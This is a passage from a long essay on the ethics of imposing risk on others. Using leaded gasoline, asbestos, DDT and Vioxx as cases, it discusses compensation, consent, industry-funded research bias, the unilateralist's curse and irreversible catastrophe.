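Drivers got engines that knocked less and pulled better on hills, and eventually more efficient cars. They also breathed some of the exhaust.

The men who made TEL earned wages and faced the greatest immediate risk. In the early plants they had to open the reaction vessels between stages and recover parts from half-molten lead with shovels and boots. Haste probably made the work more dangerous. In 1923 Irénée du Pont told his technical director to treat the project like a war order, because "every day saved means one day advantage over possible competition." Nobody was yet selling the high-compression cars that would save fuel, so a slower and safer start would have made little difference to drivers. The haste mainly helped the companies get ahead of their rivals. Joseph Leslie, a chemical operator at Bayway, spent 40 years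 in a psychiatric hospital after his injury, and most of his relatives thought he was dead until he died in 1964.

Children who lived near traffic gained the least from leaded gasoline, perhaps a few dollars a year in cheaper family travel if their parents had a car. At the peak in 1973, refiners were adding about 200,000 tons of lead a year to American gasoline. The average American child under six had 16.5 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood when gas stations began selling unleaded gasoline in the mid-1970s, and 3.6 by 1996. General Motors and Standard Oil, two of the companies that had gained most from tetraethyl lead, sold Ethyl in 1962, eleven years before EPA announced its first limits on lead.

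### Gains and risks from asbestos

Johns-Manville, later renamed Manville, had roughly 30 percent of the American asbestos market, according to *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act* (Lederer, 2005). Its customers got cheap insulation, and people who lived, worked or studied in fireproofed buildings got some protection from fire, usually with little exposure to dust. Insulators got their wages and the same protection as everyone else when they went home, but they faced a far higher risk of fatal disease.

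Some people were exposed to asbestos without ever working with it. Newhouse and Thompson (1965), in *Mesothelioma of pleura and peritoneum following exposure to asbestos in the London area*, took the histories of 76 mesothelioma patients from a London hospital. Forty had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, compared with nine of 76 patients with other diseases. Workers carried dust home on their clothes, which their wives often washed. Among patients with neither kind of exposure, about three in ten of those with mesothelioma had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory, compared with fewer than one in ten of those with other diseases.

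A worker's wife shared his wages, so she gained something from the trade that exposed her, but a neighbor who lived near the factory gained no more from it than any other member of the public.

### What innovators keep

A defender can answer that the makers' profits were small compared with what everyone else received. The best-known number for this argument comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured only about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations in the decades after the Second World War. Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004) quotes the economist Don Boudreaux's summary that society pays "a paltry $2.20 for every $100 worth of welfare" it gets from innovation.

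Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits. When a better process makes a good cheaper to produce, the innovator may hold the price up and keep the savings as profit, or competition may push the price down, passing the savings on to buyers. He estimated that innovators kept about 7 percent of the gain at first, and that this extra profit shrank by about a fifth each year as rivals caught up.

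This evidence gives the defense some support, because if buyers usually receive most of the value, a critic cannot dismiss a product's benefits by pointing to the maker's profits. It also raises a problem with requiring makers to pay for all the harm they do. Suppose a product is worth $100 to society, does $10 of harm to third parties, and earns its maker $2.20. Selling it is worthwhile overall, but a maker who had to pay the $10 would lose $7.80 and stop selling it.

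The maker could avoid this loss by raising the price $10. Buyers who were gaining $97.80 would still be far better off, and competitors could not undercut the maker if they also had to pay for the harm their products caused. If buyers would not pay the extra $10, the product was probably worth less to them than the maker claimed.

Nordhaus's 2.2 percent figure does not show that any particular hazardous product was worth selling. He studied the whole private economy, using productivity statistics that count goods sold in markets but not harms such as lead in children's blood. A product could be worth $100 to its buyers and do $300 of harm to their neighbors while its maker kept only 2.2 percent of the buyers' gain.

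The average also fits TEL badly. If $36 million had been 7 percent of the value of leaded gasoline, drivers and sellers together would have gained about $514 million a year, or 43 cents on each of Midgley's 1.2 billion gallons, roughly twice the price of gasoline. TEL's advantage over its substitutes was probably only a few cents a gallon, so the 3 cents that Midgley hoped to make may have been most of it. General Motors' patents on the additive protected the company from the competition that usually passes such gains on to buyers.

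### Compensation that winners could pay

The Kaldor-Hicks test does not require the winners to pay the losers, and there are practical reasons to judge efficiency separately from payment. To compensate every landowner who lost from the repeal of the Corn Laws, officials would have had to value each loss, and every landowner would have had a reason to exaggerate. Hicks added in 1941 that if a country consistently chose changes whose gains exceeded their losses, almost everyone would probably be better off in the long run, because the losers from one change would be among the winners from others.

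His argument is reasonable when losses are modest and fall on different people each time. A landowner whose rents drop can still enjoy cheaper cloth, but later improvements cannot compensate a man who dies of mesothelioma.

Asbestos is a good test of how compensation works in practice, because companies did set money aside for the victims. Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 and emerged in 1988, leaving a trust to pay asbestos claims against the company. The bankruptcy plan's disclosure statement had forecast that the trust would receive 83,000 to 100,000 claims over its whole life and have enough money to pay them in full. Lederer, the trust's finance chief, told the Senate that more than 100,000 people filed in the first year.

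The trust ran out of cash in July 1990, and Judge Jack Weinstein ordered it to stop nearly all payments. According to *Manville Trust for Asbestos Victims to Get Cash Infusion* (Los Angeles Times, 1990), Manville then agreed to add up to $520 million over seven years, and a new plan gave priority to the most gravely ill. Except for people in urgent medical or financial need, claimants waited until 1995, when the trust began paying 10 percent of each claim's value. Its chairman had told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that this was "unfortunately necessary." In 2001 the trust cut the rate to 5 percent.

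The forecasters had been much more accurate about cancer than about milder disease. In 1983 the epidemiologist Alexander Walker predicted 45,000 claims by 2009, but he warned that the number could pass 600,000 if large numbers of people with slight changes on their X-rays filed. They did, and about 573,000 of the claims the trust received were for conditions other than cancer, so dying claimants had to share a limited fund with many people who were much less ill.

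Payment rates at other companies' trusts ranged from 1.1 percent to 100 percent in RAND's 2010 study of 26 large trusts. RAND is a research organization, and asbestos defendants and insurers helped pay for the study. The table gives the standard value that trusts assign to a mesothelioma claim and the amount a claimant receives.

| Trust | Standard value of a mesothelioma claim | Payment rate | Payment |
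|---|---|---|---|
| Manville, 2005 | $350,000 | 5% | $17,500 |
| Celotex, 2023 | $130,000 | 7% | $9,100 |
| Median of the large trusts, 2010 | $126,000 | 25% | $27,000 |

RAND took each median separately, so the figures in the last row do not multiply exactly. The Celotex figures come from the Celotex Asbestos Trust's published schedule of values and the payment rate on its home page. Lawyers typically take about a quarter of the payment, which would leave a Celotex claimant with about $6,800.

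These amounts understate what many victims receive, because one person can claim from several trusts and also sue companies that are still solvent. RAND could not calculate each person's total because the trusts do not publish payments by person. Trusts also waste less money than lawsuits. In 2008, about 95 percent of what the trusts spent went to claimants and their lawyers, compared with an earlier estimate of 69 percent for lawsuits.

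Asbestos trusts have both cut and raised their payment rates. The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, which has an interest in limiting asbestos claims, reports in *Dubious Distribution* that 21 of the 35 trusts operating in early 2008 were later paying, on average, 60 percent of what they had paid that year. But Strand (2023), in *Three Asbestos Trusts Bump Up Payment Percentages*, describes three that raised their rates, one from 51.8 to 58.6 percent.

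The Manville trust has paid more than $5 billion to over a million people, according to Motley Rice, a law firm that sues asbestos companies. That is an average of about $5,000 each. The firm also reports $90 million for New Jersey families, including people who had not worked at the plant. The T&N Asbestos Trusts (2026) describe large numbers of claims from India against the British company Cape, mostly for mild asbestosis. Claims against Cape cost its trust only £0.78 million in the 2025 financial year.

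By 2011, about 100 companies had gone bankrupt at least partly because of asbestos, and GAO counted 60 trusts with about $37 billion in assets. If EPA's estimate of 40,000 American deaths a year is right, that would have paid about $925,000 for each death in a single year, leaving nothing for other years or for people who were ill but alive.

Asbestos could still have passed the Kaldor-Hicks test even though the trusts are short of money, because building owners and occupants also gained from it and in principle could have paid. But Nordhaus's estimate suggests why such payment is unlikely. A company that passes most of a product's value on to its customers may not have enough left to compensate the victims, while the customers keep their gains and owe nothing. Maines's proposal for national health insurance would partly correct this, because the public that benefited from asbestos would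 help pay for the sick.

Nobody created a similar fund for the children who breathed leaded exhaust, since no one could trace their losses to a particular company's gasoline.

### Whether a risk wrongs someone who escapes harm

Even full compensation after the fact may not justify an injury. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considered a rule that would let people violate each other's rights as long as they paid enough to leave the victim no worse off than before. He found two main problems with it. First, if anyone could break your arm and pay for it, everyone would live in fear, including people who were never injured and so received nothing. Second, the victim would get a worse deal than a seller does. Someone who wants to buy your land has to offer a price you will accept, which usually gives you a share of his gain, but someone who takes it and compensates you later can keep the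 whole gain. The asbestos trusts pay much less than full compensation, so they do not meet even this rule, which Nozick thought too lenient.

Nozick thought that when a community bans an ordinary and important activity because it might harm others, it should compensate the people whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. Someone barred from driving because of epilepsy, for example, should get help with the cost of taxis. Nozick thought no compensation was due for a ban on playing Russian roulette on other people.

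Under this principle, EPA could have dealt differently with the farm machines and older trucks that it protected in 1985 by leaving a little lead in gasoline. It could have banned lead in gasoline completely and paid owners whose engines needed repair. Ethyl would have had a much weaker claim to compensation, since selling one particular additive is not an ordinary activity that people need to live normal lives.

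Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that merely putting people at risk infringes their rights. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990) she imagined a man who comes home every evening and switches on his hall light. One night, through coincidences nobody could have predicted, the switch sends a flash of electricity into the house next door and burns his neighbor. Thomson thought he had infringed the neighbor's right, although he was not at fault. On this view, whether a right is infringed depends on the harm, not on how likely it was beforehand.

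Suppose two insulators breathe the same dust for thirty years, and one dies of mesothelioma while the other lives to ninety unharmed. If risk alone infringes no right, the company infringed only the first man's rights. This does not help the company much in practice, because a company that knows the odds and has enough workers can be almost certain that it will kill some of them, even if it cannot say which. And someone who accepts Thomson's doubt can still call the company reckless towards both men.

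The legal philosopher John Oberdiek disagrees with Thomson. In *Imposing Risk* (2017) he compares exposing someone to a risk with setting a trap in her path. Even if she never steps in it, she has one fewer safe route, so the trap reduces her freedom to shape her own life. This explains well how an asbestos worker's wife was wronged even if she escaped disease, since her home was less safe than she had good reason to think. But if she never learned of the danger and it never hurt her, her life went exactly as it would have gone without it. Oberdiek's view therefore depends on safe options having value for a person even when she does not notice losing them.

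The dispute matters less for leaded gasoline, because by the 1970s most American children had enough lead in their blood to cause some harm, not just a risk of harm.

### Exchanging risks fairly

Hansson's test requires that an exposure belong to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. The test covers drivers who endanger each other in the same way, but it also covers people who exchange different risks. For example, a farmer whose tractor endangers other road users may in turn have to accept some danger from the power lines that cross his land.

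Leaded gasoline came closest to passing this test among drivers who covered similar distances, since each exposed the others to lead and each saved money. It failed for families without cars. Children in driving families would grow up to enjoy cheap travel themselves, but even counted over a whole life, few parents would accept that benefit in exchange for an average loss of 5.9 IQ points. At $12 a year, roughly what a driver might have saved by the 1980s, fifty years of driving would save $600.

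Asbestos shows why Hansson's test needs fairness as well as advantage. An insulator who would otherwise have had no work might have been better off with the job, even with the dust, but the arrangement could still be unfair because his employer could have controlled the dust at modest cost but kept the money instead. Spraying houses with DDT in a malarial district probably passes, since it protects the same family that breathes the insecticide. Spraying cotton is harder to justify to villagers downwind, who may get neither the profit nor the protection and may later face resistant mosquitoes.

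### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

The simplest way to answer these objections would be to show that the people at risk agreed. Actual consent means someone knew the important facts, had a reasonable chance to refuse, and said yes. Tacit consent means her conduct, such as staying in a place, counts as agreement. Hypothetical consent means she would have agreed if told the facts and asked.

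| People at risk | Actual consent | Tacit consent | Hypothetical consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEL and asbestos workers | They took the job, usually without the full facts | They could quit, at a cost | Plausible for the work with proper precautions |
| Children near traffic | None | None | Very doubtful |
| Families in DDT-sprayed houses | Possible, if sprayers explain and ask | Weak | Likely where malaria is common |
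| Villagers near sprayed cotton | Seldom sought | Weak | Doubtful without a share of the gain |
| Vioxx patients | They took the drug, but often without the heart findings | Adds nothing | Depends on the patient |

The workers are the hardest group to classify. Men at Bayway called TEL "loony gas," so they knew it could affect the mind. But du Pont engineers who visited the plant in September 1924, weeks before the disaster, judged its safety precautions "grossly inadequate," according to a confidential company report that Kovarik quotes. A worker who knew the vapor was unpleasant but didn't know that experts thought the plant unsafe had agreed to a smaller risk than the one he ran. After the deaths, Midgley blamed the victims for failing to follow instructions.

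Wages can count as payment for risk only when workers know enough about the risk to demand more. If two factories offer the same pay and everyone knows that one has poisonous air, that factory has to raise its wages or clean the air to attract workers. It doesn't have to do either if nobody outside the office knows about the air.

Tacit consent is a weak defense when people have no reasonable way to refuse. John Locke argued that anyone who merely travels on a country's highways tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, though he could leave only by jumping into the sea. A family could escape leaded exhaust by leaving the city, but only if they knew about the harm and could afford to move, and the children had no choice.

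Maines relies on hypothetical consent when she says that Americans would probably have accepted asbestos even with full knowledge. This may be true of parents thinking about school fires, but her claim also covers insulators, who had the most to lose and whose answer would have depended on whether they were offered masks and better ventilation. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected more generally that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all." Hypothetical consent can be evidence that an arrangement is fair, but it does not bind people as a promise does.

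Hypothetical consent is most useful when nobody can ask for actual consent, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient, and it is a poor substitute when someone could have asked and did not. Imagining a person who does not know whether she will be an insulation worker or a schoolchild does not help either, because, as Fried argued, she would usually choose whatever is best on average.

### Asking people without stopping everything

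Requiring everyone's consent to every risk would let one resident stop all traffic, and another might refuse a harmless project to extract money. That is a good reason not to give each person a veto over small risks that nearly everyone shares, but a much weaker reason not to ask for consent from the few people who bear the largest risks. Standard Oil had 49 men working with the additive at Bayway and could have told each of them what du Pont's engineers thought. The insulators had a union, which could have negotiated for respirators and dust control if employers had shared what they knew.

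When a risk falls on a whole town, its representatives can decide whether to accept it. Swedish law gives a municipality a near-veto over a nuclear waste repository in its area. In 2020 the council of Östhammar, where many people already worked in the nuclear industry, voted to accept one for spent fuel. A majority vote in the council does not amount to consent from residents who opposed the repository, or from people who will live there in a thousand years. But the council had time to study the plan and the power to reject it, so the company had to persuade it. The public health officials who met in Washington in 1925 had no power to reject TEL.

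The more people a risk affects, the harder it is to find a body that can consent on behalf of them all. Drivers in one city put lead into air that people in the next town breathed, and a catastrophe from frontier AI could reach billions of people who have never used the technology. Governments can use opinion surveys to learn what the public thinks of such risks, but respondents have no power to refuse the risks.

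A company that cannot ask everyone for consent can still meet some of the conditions that make consent worth having. It can publish what it knows about the danger, take the precautions an informed person would insist on, and pay into a fund before anyone falls ill. Manville's trust began with about $2.2 billion in 1988, after most of the workers it would pay had already breathed the dust. If the company had instead paid a charge on each ton of asbestos it sold, the price would have included part of the cost of the disease when customers were deciding whether to buy.

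## Firms as judges of their own products

A government that wanted to charge Manville for each ton of asbestos it sold would have needed an estimate of how many people that ton would kill. The company had better information than anyone else, but it also had a reason to want a low estimate. Makers of new products are often in this position, because they know about the product first and pay for most of the early research on it.

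### How an estimate can mislead without a false statement

Suppose a company sells a weedkiller. Farmers and railways gain $100 million a year from using it instead of letting the weeds grow, but only $20 million from using it instead of the best rival product, which harms nobody. Each year the weedkiller does $10 million of harm to the people who spray it and $15 million to people who live nearby. Each year of use also does $30 million of harm through cancers that appear 20 years later.

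| What the company counts | Benefit ($ million) | Harm ($ million) | Net benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over no weedkiller, injuries to sprayers | 100 | 10 | +90 |
| Gain over the best rival, injuries to sprayers | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| The same, plus harm to neighbors | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| The same, plus later cancers | 20 | 55 | −35 |

Every row is accurate as long as the company explains what it counted. The rows differ only in the baseline, the population and the time span. The company could make the top row look even better by counting its employees' wages as a benefit, although most of them would have found work elsewhere.

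The company also chooses which studies to run. If it never follows its sprayers for 20 years, it can truthfully say that no study has linked the weedkiller to cancer. It can also choose which finished studies to publish. Suppose it runs ten trials against an equally good rival, and by chance its own product does better in five. If it publishes those five and one of the others, readers will see it win five trials out of six.

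Similar choices shaped the historical cases. Howard counted fuel that future engines would save, the 1926 committee examined only adult men, and the VIGOR paper used an earlier cutoff date for counting heart attacks than for counting stomach events.

### Who studied leaded gasoline

According to Kovarik, when General Motors paid the Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust from leaded gasoline, the contract gave the company control over the results and their release date. The Bureau published its reassuring report when the company told the government it was time, on 31 October 1924, the day after the fifth Bayway worker died. Hamilton and others objected that the staff had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up as it would in a city street.

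The Surgeon General's committee then estimated how much lead cars would put into the air. Nobody had measured this in the street, so the committee relied on a test by an Ethyl researcher, Graham Edgar. He ran an engine on leaded gasoline for 1,000 hours and found that 70 percent of the lead was missing from the exhaust, so he concluded that it "must have remained in the engine." He traced half of the other 30 percent to the crankcase oil, which left 15 percent to reach the street. Committee member Reed Hunt of Harvard used these figures to make a "very tentative" estimate that traffic would add about 0.02 micrograms of lead to each cubic meter of air.

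Edgar's conclusion could not hold for long. If a gallon contained 2 grams of lead and a car burned 600 gallons a year, the engine would have gained about 840 grams of lead, nearly two pounds, every year. The fuel also contained bromine to prevent such a buildup. Kovarik thinks an engine would store lead only at first, that Edgar must have known this, and that the miscalculation was deliberate. Another possibility is that Edgar could not catch the fine particles in the exhaust and had little reason to keep looking.

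In 1961 the Public Health Service found 1.4 to 25 micrograms of lead per cubic meter in the air of Los Angeles, Cincinnati and Philadelphia, 70 to 1,250 times Hunt's estimate. Edgar's test explains only a small part of this difference, since assuming that all the lead escaped would have raised Hunt's figure only about sevenfold. Far more cars were burning leaded gasoline by 1961, but nobody independent of the industry had measured the air in the intervening 35 years, so nobody had corrected the estimate as traffic grew.

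The main reason was an arrangement Kehoe proposed. At the 1925 conference he promised that if anyone showed that leaded gasoline was an actual danger to the public, the companies would stop distributing it "from that moment." Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, explains why this promise carried little risk for Ethyl. Sales would continue if the fuel was harmless, and they would also continue for many years if it was harmful, because proof would take that long, especially if the industry controlled most of the research.

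The industry soon controlled most of the research. The Public Health Service refused to fund the studies that its own committee had recommended, and accepted Kehoe's advice to leave them to "the industry most concerned." The lead industry built and equipped Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. He was also Ethyl's medical director. In 1966 he told a Senate subcommittee that his laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population, with money from the makers and distributors of lead additives.

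*Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* recounts that shortly before the 1925 conference, Henderson asked whether the government would follow scientific experts or let commercial interests put profit first. For the next 40 years the leading expert, Kehoe, worked for the commercial interests. He may have been sincere. *The Polluters* (Howard, 2011), a review of a history of industrial pollution, describes many of the scientists who helped polluters as intelligent and often well-meaning people who thought they knew best.

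Kehoe had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months, sometimes years, and found that they eventually excreted about as much as they took in. He concluded that absorbing some lead was natural, that the body could cope with it, and that it did no harm below a threshold far above the public's exposure. In 1966 he said that doctors had not found lead poisoning in young children with less than about 80 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, 16 times the level that prompted clinical concern in 2015.

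Kehoe's reasoning had two weaknesses. A person can excrete as much lead as she absorbs and still be harmed by the lead already in her body. He also treated the amount of lead in ordinary Americans as natural, although they had all been eating and breathing lead from industry.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered the error while trying to calculate the age of the Earth. Uranium decays into lead, so he had to measure tiny amounts of lead in meteorites. Lead from the air, his clothes and his hair kept contaminating his samples. Once he learned to keep it out, he could estimate how much lead was natural. In 1965 he estimated that Americans' blood contained at least 100 times the natural level of lead. He also estimated that the air had contained 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic meter before industry, compared with more than 1 microgram in American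 cities. He argued that lead could do damage too slight for a doctor to detect.

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's article for the journal. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publication so that the conclusions could be "faced and demolished." When both men testified to the Senate in 1966, Patterson said that people who wanted to sell lead additives and people who wanted to guard public health would draw different conclusions from the same numbers. According to Kovarik, Patterson lost his research funding and nearly his job because oil company employees on the institute's board of visitors pressed his dean to let him go. Studies of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediments later confirmed that most of the lead in their upper layers came from human activity.

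### Asbestos makers and their insurers

By 1929, life insurers considered asbestos work dangerous. That year, asbestos industry officials asked one of them, Metropolitan Life, to find out whether dust was a hazard in their plants. Three of the insurer's staff reported the results in *Effects of inhalation of asbestos dust on lungs of asbestos workers* (Lanza, McConnell and Fehnel, 1935), which the Public Health Service published.

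Science for the People's *Asbestos*, an article in an activist magazine, reports that the study had positive findings of disease in 67 of the 126 workers and doubtful ones in another 39. The magazine objects that publication gave the government's stamp of approval to a study that the industry had started and paid for. Egilman, Bird and Lee (2014), in *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law*, argue that the public learned of the dangers of asbestos and silica several decades after the industry did, largely because of Metropolitan Life and the manufacturers.

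Johns-Manville also began paying for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State in 1929. In October 1948 an executive of Keasbey & Mattison, another asbestos manufacturer, wrote to Vandiver Brown of Johns-Manville to thank him for a copy of the laboratory's new report and his comments on it, and to accept an invitation to lunch in the Johns-Manville board room. Sponsors often comment on research they have paid for, and the letter does not show what the companies decided to do with the report. Lilienfeld (1991), in *The silence*, reviewed the industry's conduct more widely and concluded that asbestos companies and many of their insurers had systematically developed evidence that asbestos causes cancer and suppressed it.

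Many of the documents behind these histories became public through lawsuits. Lawyers for sick workers were looking for misconduct, so the surviving record may contain more of it than a random sample of company files would. But without the lawsuits, most of the files would have stayed private.

### Company-funded trials of drugs and devices

A few notorious cases cannot show how common such bias is. The best evidence comes from medicine, because most published trials name their funders. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international organization that assesses medical evidence, covers 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies.

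Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (plausible range 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 company-funded ones would. For harms, the plausible range was 0.64 to 2.93, which is too wide to support any conclusion.

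The usual checks on a study's quality did not explain the difference. Company-funded trials were as good as other trials at assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and better at concealing who was taking which drug, but their conclusions agreed less often with their results. Bero, one of the reviewers, said in a University of Sydney (2017) announcement that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases."

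Companies might get better results because they choose better drugs to test. To rule this out, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. Wyeth, for example, was the only funder of 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

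Across the antidepressants and antipsychotics Oostrom studied, a drug looked 49 percent more effective when its maker had sponsored the trial. It was the most effective drug in its trial about 67 percent of the time with sponsorship and 39 percent without. Most of this gap arose because companies were more likely to publish trials in which their drug had done well, and the gap shrank when she added unpublished trials. She found no sign that sponsors had designed trials to favor their drugs, though she could check only the features that the reports described.

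Her explanation fits the results of Adda, Decker and Ottaviani in *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*. They found no unusual cluster of results just beyond the threshold for statistical significance among drug trials in the US government's registry. Such a cluster would appear if companies often adjusted their analyses until a drug passed the test.

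Recent company-funded trials still strongly favor the sponsor's product. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* finds that the product did well in 92 percent of trials that companies funded alone and 80 percent of those they funded with others. The evidence from surgery is less consistent. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies of surgical research. Five found a link between company funding and positive results, and six did not.

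### When any one of several firms can go ahead

Several firms can make a bad collective decision even if none of them is biased. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider cases where any one of several people or firms can do something that affects everyone. Each estimates the value of acting honestly but imperfectly, and the most optimistic one decides whether it happens. Bostrom and colleagues call the resulting excess of bad decisions the unilateralist's curse. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia, but it took only one to do it. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released some, thinking a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

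Suppose that a project is harmful, that each of N firms has a probability p of mistakenly judging it beneficial, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With ten firms and a 10 percent error rate, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35 percent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore 65 percent.

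| Number of firms | Each errs 5% of the time | Each errs 10% of the time | Each errs 16% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| 4 | 19% | 34% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 82% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | 97% |

The last column matches an example from Bostrom and colleagues, in which the project's true loss equals a firm's typical error (one standard deviation). A financial interest makes the problem worse. If hope of profit raised each firm's error rate from 10 to 20 percent, the chance that at least one of ten would go ahead would rise from 65 to 89 percent.

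Real firms read many of the same studies, so their errors are not independent and the true chance is lower than the table's figure. But a shared source can also mislead all of them, as Kehoe's laboratory misled much of American medicine about lead.

A firm that understands the curse can require a higher estimated value before it acts. In one version of the model, where good and bad projects are equally common, two firms should each go ahead only if they estimate a project's value at more than 0.54 times a firm's typical error. With four firms, each estimate should exceed the typical error itself. Firms can also share their data, take a vote or accept a common rule. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 settled on safety guidelines.

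Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that progress has often come from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They also point out that the curse works in reverse when any one of several parties can block a project. If ten agencies each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial product, and any of them could stop it, the product would have a 65 percent chance of being blocked.

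### What firms know and what outsiders get wrong

Firms usually understand their products better than outsiders do. Du Pont's engineers recognized the danger at Bayway before the deaths, and Merck's own trials exposed the risk of Vioxx. Oostrom also cites estimates that companies fund 70 percent of clinical trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. Excluding companies from research would leave many questions unanswered.

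Outside judges can also be biased. When EPA was deciding how to regulate lead in gasoline, it paid the National Research Council for an independent assessment. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, several people who worked on the 1972 report had ties to the oil and lead-additive industries. EPA did not rely on the report, but the lead industry used it in its publicity.

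Scientists who take no company money still have careers and reputations to protect. Schachtman Law's *Selikoff Timeline & Asbestos Litigation History (Revised)* argues that Selikoff was wrong on many issues and that people came to trust him more than his evidence justified. The writer defended asbestos companies and may be biased, but even a scientist who is right about the main danger can exaggerate others.

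Academic researchers can also have a stronger interest than a company in finding that a drug works. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of laboratory research on cholesterol-lowering drugs, found an average effect of 1.99 in studies with no company funding and 0.73 in studies funded only by companies. Companies alone funded only three of the studies, but the gap has a plausible explanation. A company wants to know whether a drug works before it spends millions on human trials, while an academic needs a result worth publishing.

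### Public money, registration and approval before sale

In 1925 Burnham demanded that the government pay for the whole investigation, but that dealt with only part of the problem. The committee still took its crucial figure from Ethyl's laboratory, and the public money stopped while sales were still growing. Public funding is useful only if it lasts as long as the product is on sale and pays for the most important measurements. The industry could have supplied the money without choosing the scientists. A charge of a tenth of a cent on each of the 1.2 billion gallons that Midgley hoped to sell would have raised $1.2 million a year, a thirtieth of the profit he expected.

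Companies that must register their studies still run the research themselves, but they can't hide it as easily. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Oostrom found that the advantage of company-sponsored drugs shrank afterwards, although other rules and attitudes were changing at the same time. Makers of chemicals and fuels could register their safety studies in the same way. Registration would not reveal studies that a company chose not to do, so regulators would also need the power to require them.

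When a product needs approval before sale, regulators decide whether it can be sold. A company that wants to sell a new antidepressant in the United States has to give its trial results to the FDA, which recommends three to five controlled trials. The company still designs and pays for most of them, and some dangers become clear only after approval, as they did with Vioxx. Approval also delays good drugs. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, about 500 people it would have saved die during a six-month review.

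The government did not gain effective power to act on the suspected danger of leaded gasoline until the 1970s. EPA announced limits on lead in 1973, and Ethyl sued. In 1975 J. F. Cole, a defender of the fuel, was still arguing that ignorance of lead's effects was "a reason for continued research but not a reason for stringent restrictions." In 1976, fifty years after Kehoe made his promise, a federal appeals court upheld the limits. It ruled that the Clean Air Act was precautionary and did not require EPA to prove actual harm first, so the companies could no longer keep selling leaded gasoline simply because nobody had proved it harmful.

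Approval works best when a regulator can test a finished product before anyone outside the company is exposed to it. If the danger may arise during development, outsiders need access earlier, which is one reason some frontier AI developers have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies.

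## Uncertain benefits against an irreversible catastrophe

Leaded gasoline, asbestos, DDT and Vioxx all stayed on sale too long, but regulators or makers eventually restricted each of them. Much of the harm was irreversible, meaning that nobody could undo it or compensate for it after discovering it. No trust fund could cure a man with mesothelioma, and nothing could restore the IQ points that children born in the late 1960s lost to lead. But society survived to learn from the damage, and later children grew up with far less lead in their blood.

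If a product caused a catastrophe that killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the harm and withdraw the product. Society would therefore have to decide beforehand whether to allow it.

### Expected value when everyone could die

By the same arithmetic as for the solvent, a 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths. The World Health Organization estimates that asbestos at work kills 200,000 people a year, so it would take 400 years to kill that many. A product that saved a million lives a year would take 80 years to offset those deaths, even without counting the people who would never be born.

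An expected death toll is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. For a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, a 0.01 percent chance gives an expected toll of 800,000 deaths, and a 10 percent chance gives 800 million. There are no past cases to show which probability is closer to the truth.

Repeating the risk also makes averages misleading. The solvent's makers can offset losses in bad years with gains in good ones. But suppose a technology makes the world 5 percent richer every year and carries a 1 percent annual chance of extinction. The chance of surviving 50 years is 0.99 to the fiftieth power, or 61 percent, and the chance of surviving a century is 37 percent. An extinction would leave no later good years to offset the loss.

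### The value of waiting

Waiting can be worth more than releasing a product now, even if releasing it now has a positive expected value. Suppose a company has a product that would bring $10 billion of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it does $150 billion of irreversible harm. The expected value of releasing it now is 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150, or $5 billion. Now suppose a study during the first period would show for certain whether it is dangerous. If the company waits and releases the product only if it is safe, there is a 90 percent chance of gaining the second period's $10 billion benefit, for an expected value of $9 billion.

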